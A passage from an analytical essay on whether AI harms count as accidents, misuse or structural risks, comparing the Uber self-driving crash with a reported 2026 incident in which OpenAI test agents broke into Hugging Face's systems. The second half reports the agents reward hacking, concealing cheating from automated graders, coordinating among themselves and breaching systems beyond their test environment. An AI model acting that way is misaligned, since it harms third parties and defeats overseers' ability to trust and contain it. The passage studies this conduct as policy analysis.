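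The counterfactual test gives different results for this particular crash and for crashes of this kind. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so one person behaving differently might well have saved Herzberg. On that reading, the crash was not structural. But the NTSB also described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of automation complacency. Even if a different operator had stayed alert that night, another might have looked away on a later one, so replacing one operator does much less to prevent crashes of this kind. Uber could still have reduced the risk of such crashes with its own cars without anyone else's help, and did so afterwards by putting a second operator back in each car and changing how the braking worked.

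The remedies look more structural than the probable cause. The NTSB directed only one of its six recommendations to Uber, and the other five to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona and an association of state vehicle officials. In those five, it sought compulsory safety reports and advance review of plans for tests on public roads, which would apply to any company that wanted to run such tests.

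The NTSB calls its publication an accident report, though by law it does not assign blame. This use of "accident" therefore supports neither Krueger, who thought the word excused people, nor Shah, who thought it could accuse them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under the three headings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the problems as intended.

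The attack on Hugging Face looked like misuse before anyone knew where it had come from. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and, on 16 July, disclosed it as the work of an autonomous agent whose owner it did not know. After OpenAI came forward five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). The same attack moved out of the misuse category because people had learned more about the intentions of the humans behind it.

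The accident heading fits much better, at least in its 2019 meaning of an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and said the incident reflected "misaligned behavior". It explained the behavior technically as reward hacking, one of the five accident problems that Amodei and colleagues described ten years earlier. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) files his posts about the incident under "accidental-cyberattacks".

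Google DeepMind's scheme splits the old accident category into misalignment, where the system knew what it was doing, and mistakes, where it did not. Published accounts differ on which applies here. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have thought of their behaviour as cheating, and a Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in August, OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, and that their written reasoning was highly explicit about this. OpenAI had access to that reasoning, so its account is better evidence on this point, and it favours misalignment over a mistake.

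Whether the incident was structural depends on whose incentives one examines. The AI agents certainly had bad incentives. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some models for getting answers in unintended ways, and that such behaviour had increased during training. If an AI agent counts as an actor, these incentives are a structural cause, but then all reward hacking would be structural and the distinction between structural risks and accidents would disappear. The 2019 argument preserves that distinction only if it refers to the incentives of people and organisations.

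There is little published evidence about OpenAI's own incentives. OpenAI attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages among agents, and did not list commercial pressure as a cause. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident does not fit well with the simplest story about racing, in which a company hurries an unsafe product to market. OpenAI ran the test partly to decide what safeguards its models needed, and had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. It did say that its controls had balanced security against usefulness. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked whether a technology creates new trade-offs between safety and performance, and this was one, but OpenAI did not connect it with competition.

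Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a more serious problem in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

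Applying Krueger's list of legal grades would require knowing what OpenAI's staff knew at each of these points. OpenAI said that the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. If so, the closest grades would be negligence or accident, depending on what those leaders should have realised. Recklessness would require someone to have understood the danger and carried on. The report is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and no court has used it to settle the matter.

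The counterfactual test again depends on who counts as an agent. Changing one AI agent would probably have made little difference, since agents shared what they found and others repeated it. But one company, OpenAI, could have prevented the whole incident by stopping the tests in June. It would not have needed a competitor's agreement, because all the AI agents were its own.

OpenAI's remedies reflect this. It said the lessons extended to the entire industry, but its plan consists of measures it can take by itself: containing models more securely, monitoring them, training them better and responding faster to incidents. The NTSB had a mandate to make recommendations to governments, and it addressed most of its recommendations to them. Part of the difference may therefore come from who investigated. A company explaining its own incident has an obvious reason to list measures within its control,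 and may be badly placed to report on the pressures it works under. The absence of structural causes from OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

### How the choice changes a count

With only these two cases, the number of structural ones can be anything from zero to two.

| Rule for counting a case as structural | Uber crash | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| It is neither an accident nor misuse | No | No |
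| Changing one party's behaviour would have made little difference | No for this crash, but arguably for crashes of its kind | No if the party is OpenAI, yes if it is one AI agent |
| Incentives contributed to it | Yes, on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account | Yes for the AI agents, not shown for OpenAI |

The choice of rule also affects larger counts. Three of the 20 British systemic safety grants qualified as structural under a test close to the second rule. A project on learning from AI incidents might also qualify under the third rule, if it studied why organisations ignore warnings. The third rule is the easiest to satisfy because almost every organisation has incentives of some kind, so a researcher who used it would need to show that particular incentives had made the harm more likely.

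Clarke's later advice creates the opposite problem for anyone measuring uptake. A technical researcher who followed it would ask about malice, incompetence and incentives in every case, and would have absorbed the main point of the 2019 article. But they would have no reason to use a structural heading, or even the word "structural", so a search for either would miss their work.
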